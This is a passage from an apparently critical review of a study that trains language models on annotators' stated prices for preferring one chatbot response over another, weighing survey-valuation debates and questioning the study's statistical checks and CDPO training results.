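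Yes-or-no questions would have their own problems. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) call them the field's dominant format but note that each answer contains little information, which can make the estimates imprecise. The stated price also anchors people's answers. In the museum experiment with seabirds and road accidents, yes-or-no questions implied average payments two to four times as high as open questions did, depending on the statistical method. Carson attributes differences between formats to the incentives they create, but Kahneman and colleagues found much the same inflation when people estimated the height of a redwood, which incentives can't explain.

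One of the defenders' arguments counts against CardinalPrefs. Critics propose an adding-up test, in which the price of a whole must equal the price of one part plus the price of the rest once people have that part. Carson replies that people fail this test even with coffee and pizza, and the 1997 review adds that the test depends on quasi-linear utility. This is a fair defence of an environmental survey that prices one complete programme, but Whitfill and Slocum can't use it, because their proof assumes quasi-linear utility and their method adds up prices across prompts.

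Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Exxon paid for much of the research criticizing these surveys after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, including the Alaskan study, and Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment. In 1993, an official panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that good surveys were reliable enough to be a starting point for assessing damages in court.

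Economists still disagree about the method. Hausman (2012) called it "hopeless", citing exaggerated payments, insensitivity to scope, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. According to an OECD review, he thinks respondents "invent their answers on the fly". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied in *From Hopeless to Curious?* that the debate was far from over, and a 2024 paper from Appalachian State University shows economists still arguing over the adding-up test. The gap Hausman cites is relevant to CardinalPrefs, which asks only about paying. Annotators might demand far more to accept dangerous medical advice than they would offer to avoid it.

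Better presentation can help. Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, found that payments did respond to scope when people watched high-quality videos of the Amazon rainforest, and that virtual reality worked no better. An annotator who reads two paragraphs of text gets much less help picturing what is at stake.

### Three checks on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum checked the quality of their data in three ways. First, they plotted the scaled amounts and took the single smooth peak as a sign that combining annotators had caused no problems. But scaling gives every annotator the same spread, so their amounts would overlap even if a unit meant something different to each of them. The peak was also sharper than the logistic curve they associate with the Bradley-Terry model. However, that model describes random errors on a single pair, while the plot covers thousands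 of pairs and its shape depends on how close the responses in each pair were.

Second, they randomly drew one pair with a high amount and one with a low amount. The low pair, at 0.13, contained two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". The high pair, at 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and the text "#NAME?". Spreadsheets show that error when they read text as a formula, so that response probably came from a damaged file rather than a chatbot. The annotator was right to prefer the full answer, but the example is weak evidence of how people price real mistakes.

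For the third check, the researchers trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then compared each model's score gaps with the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 55.92 percent smaller. They argue that the two models' errors would have been similar if the amounts were only noise, or if the choices already captured how strong the preferences were.

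That doesn't follow, because squared error also depends on how widely the scores are spread. Choose units in which the amounts average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If a model's gaps also average 0, have a standard deviation of *k* and correlate with the amounts at ρ, its mean squared error is

1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ.

Training by squared error pushes *k* towards ρ, where the error is smallest. Training on choices doesn't, because its scores are in log odds. Suppose the amounts were pure noise, so that ρ is 0 for both models. The model trained on amounts would learn to predict 0 for every pair, with an error of 1. A model trained on choices, with a spread of 1, would have an error of 2. Training on amounts would therefore halve the error, even though neither model had learned anything about the amounts.

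The table shows that if both models predict the amounts equally well, with a correlation of 0.3, the model trained on amounts has an error of 0.91.

| Spread of the scores learned from choices | Error of that model | Apparent reduction from using amounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 35% |
| 1.37 | 2.05 | 56% |
| 2 | 3.80 | 76% |

The researchers rescaled the amounts to match the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry scores, which would put their comparison near the second row. A fair test would also multiply the scores learned from choices by the constant that best fits them to the amounts, as in the first row. The paper reports neither this adjustment nor a result for a model that always predicts 0.

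Another result suggests that spread explains most of the reduction. On new pairs, the CardinalPrefs models picked the annotators' preferred response only about 51 percent of the time, whether they had learned from amounts or choices. These appear to be the models from the error check, and if so, neither is likely to have predicted the amounts well. The check doesn't show that choices contain no information about size. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that choices must contain some, since reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work badly if the gaps were arbitrary.

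### Training on the amounts

In one of their three training experiments, Whitfill and Slocum ran a simulation with a reward model in place of people. CDPO learned from the exact gap between two responses' scores, while ordinary DPO learned only which response scored higher. The chatbot trained with CDPO gained 50 percent more reward, and after 2,000 steps it had already passed the level DPO reached in 14,000. The researchers infer that CDPO would do better even with a tenth of the data, although their figures support only a seventh. The simulation shows how much accurate amounts would help, but its labels had none of the faults of the prices people give.

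In another experiment, they trained the language model Mistral-7B on CardinalPrefs itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the annotators' amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Picks the preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
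| Picks the preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the researchers hoped, CDPO did better on substance and lost some accuracy on style. But weighted by importance, both models chose the wrong response more often than the right one. The style figures match six and five correct answers out of nine, so that difference may come from a single pair. The paper describes the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 percent more wins, which on 500 prompts means about 30 wins instead of 19.

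The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changing the penalty moved CDPO's accuracy from 34 to 65 percent and DPO's from 34 to 51. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at all three settings, but swings that large suggest a small test set or unstable training. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

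CDPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its data, so even a reliable gain might not come from the amounts annotators gave. A control could keep the squared error but set every amount to the same figure. If the gain disappeared, the amounts must have mattered.

The remaining experiment gives the best evidence that prices contain useful information about size. Annotators judged two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, priced the improvements and said which model they preferred overall. CDPO, which used the prices, identified the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, while DPO, which used only the three choices, identified it in 83 percent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these the annotator was indifferent, so either answer counted as right. CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36 cases and DPO in 4.

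People's prices therefore predicted their overall verdicts better than counting wins did. However, some people may have just added up their own prices, and the researchers chose this design after trying several and seeing promising results. The task was also much easier than pricing a training set, because each annotator priced only three prompts on a personal scale and then judged the total themselves. In CardinalPrefs, the amounts come from five people who never priced the same pair.
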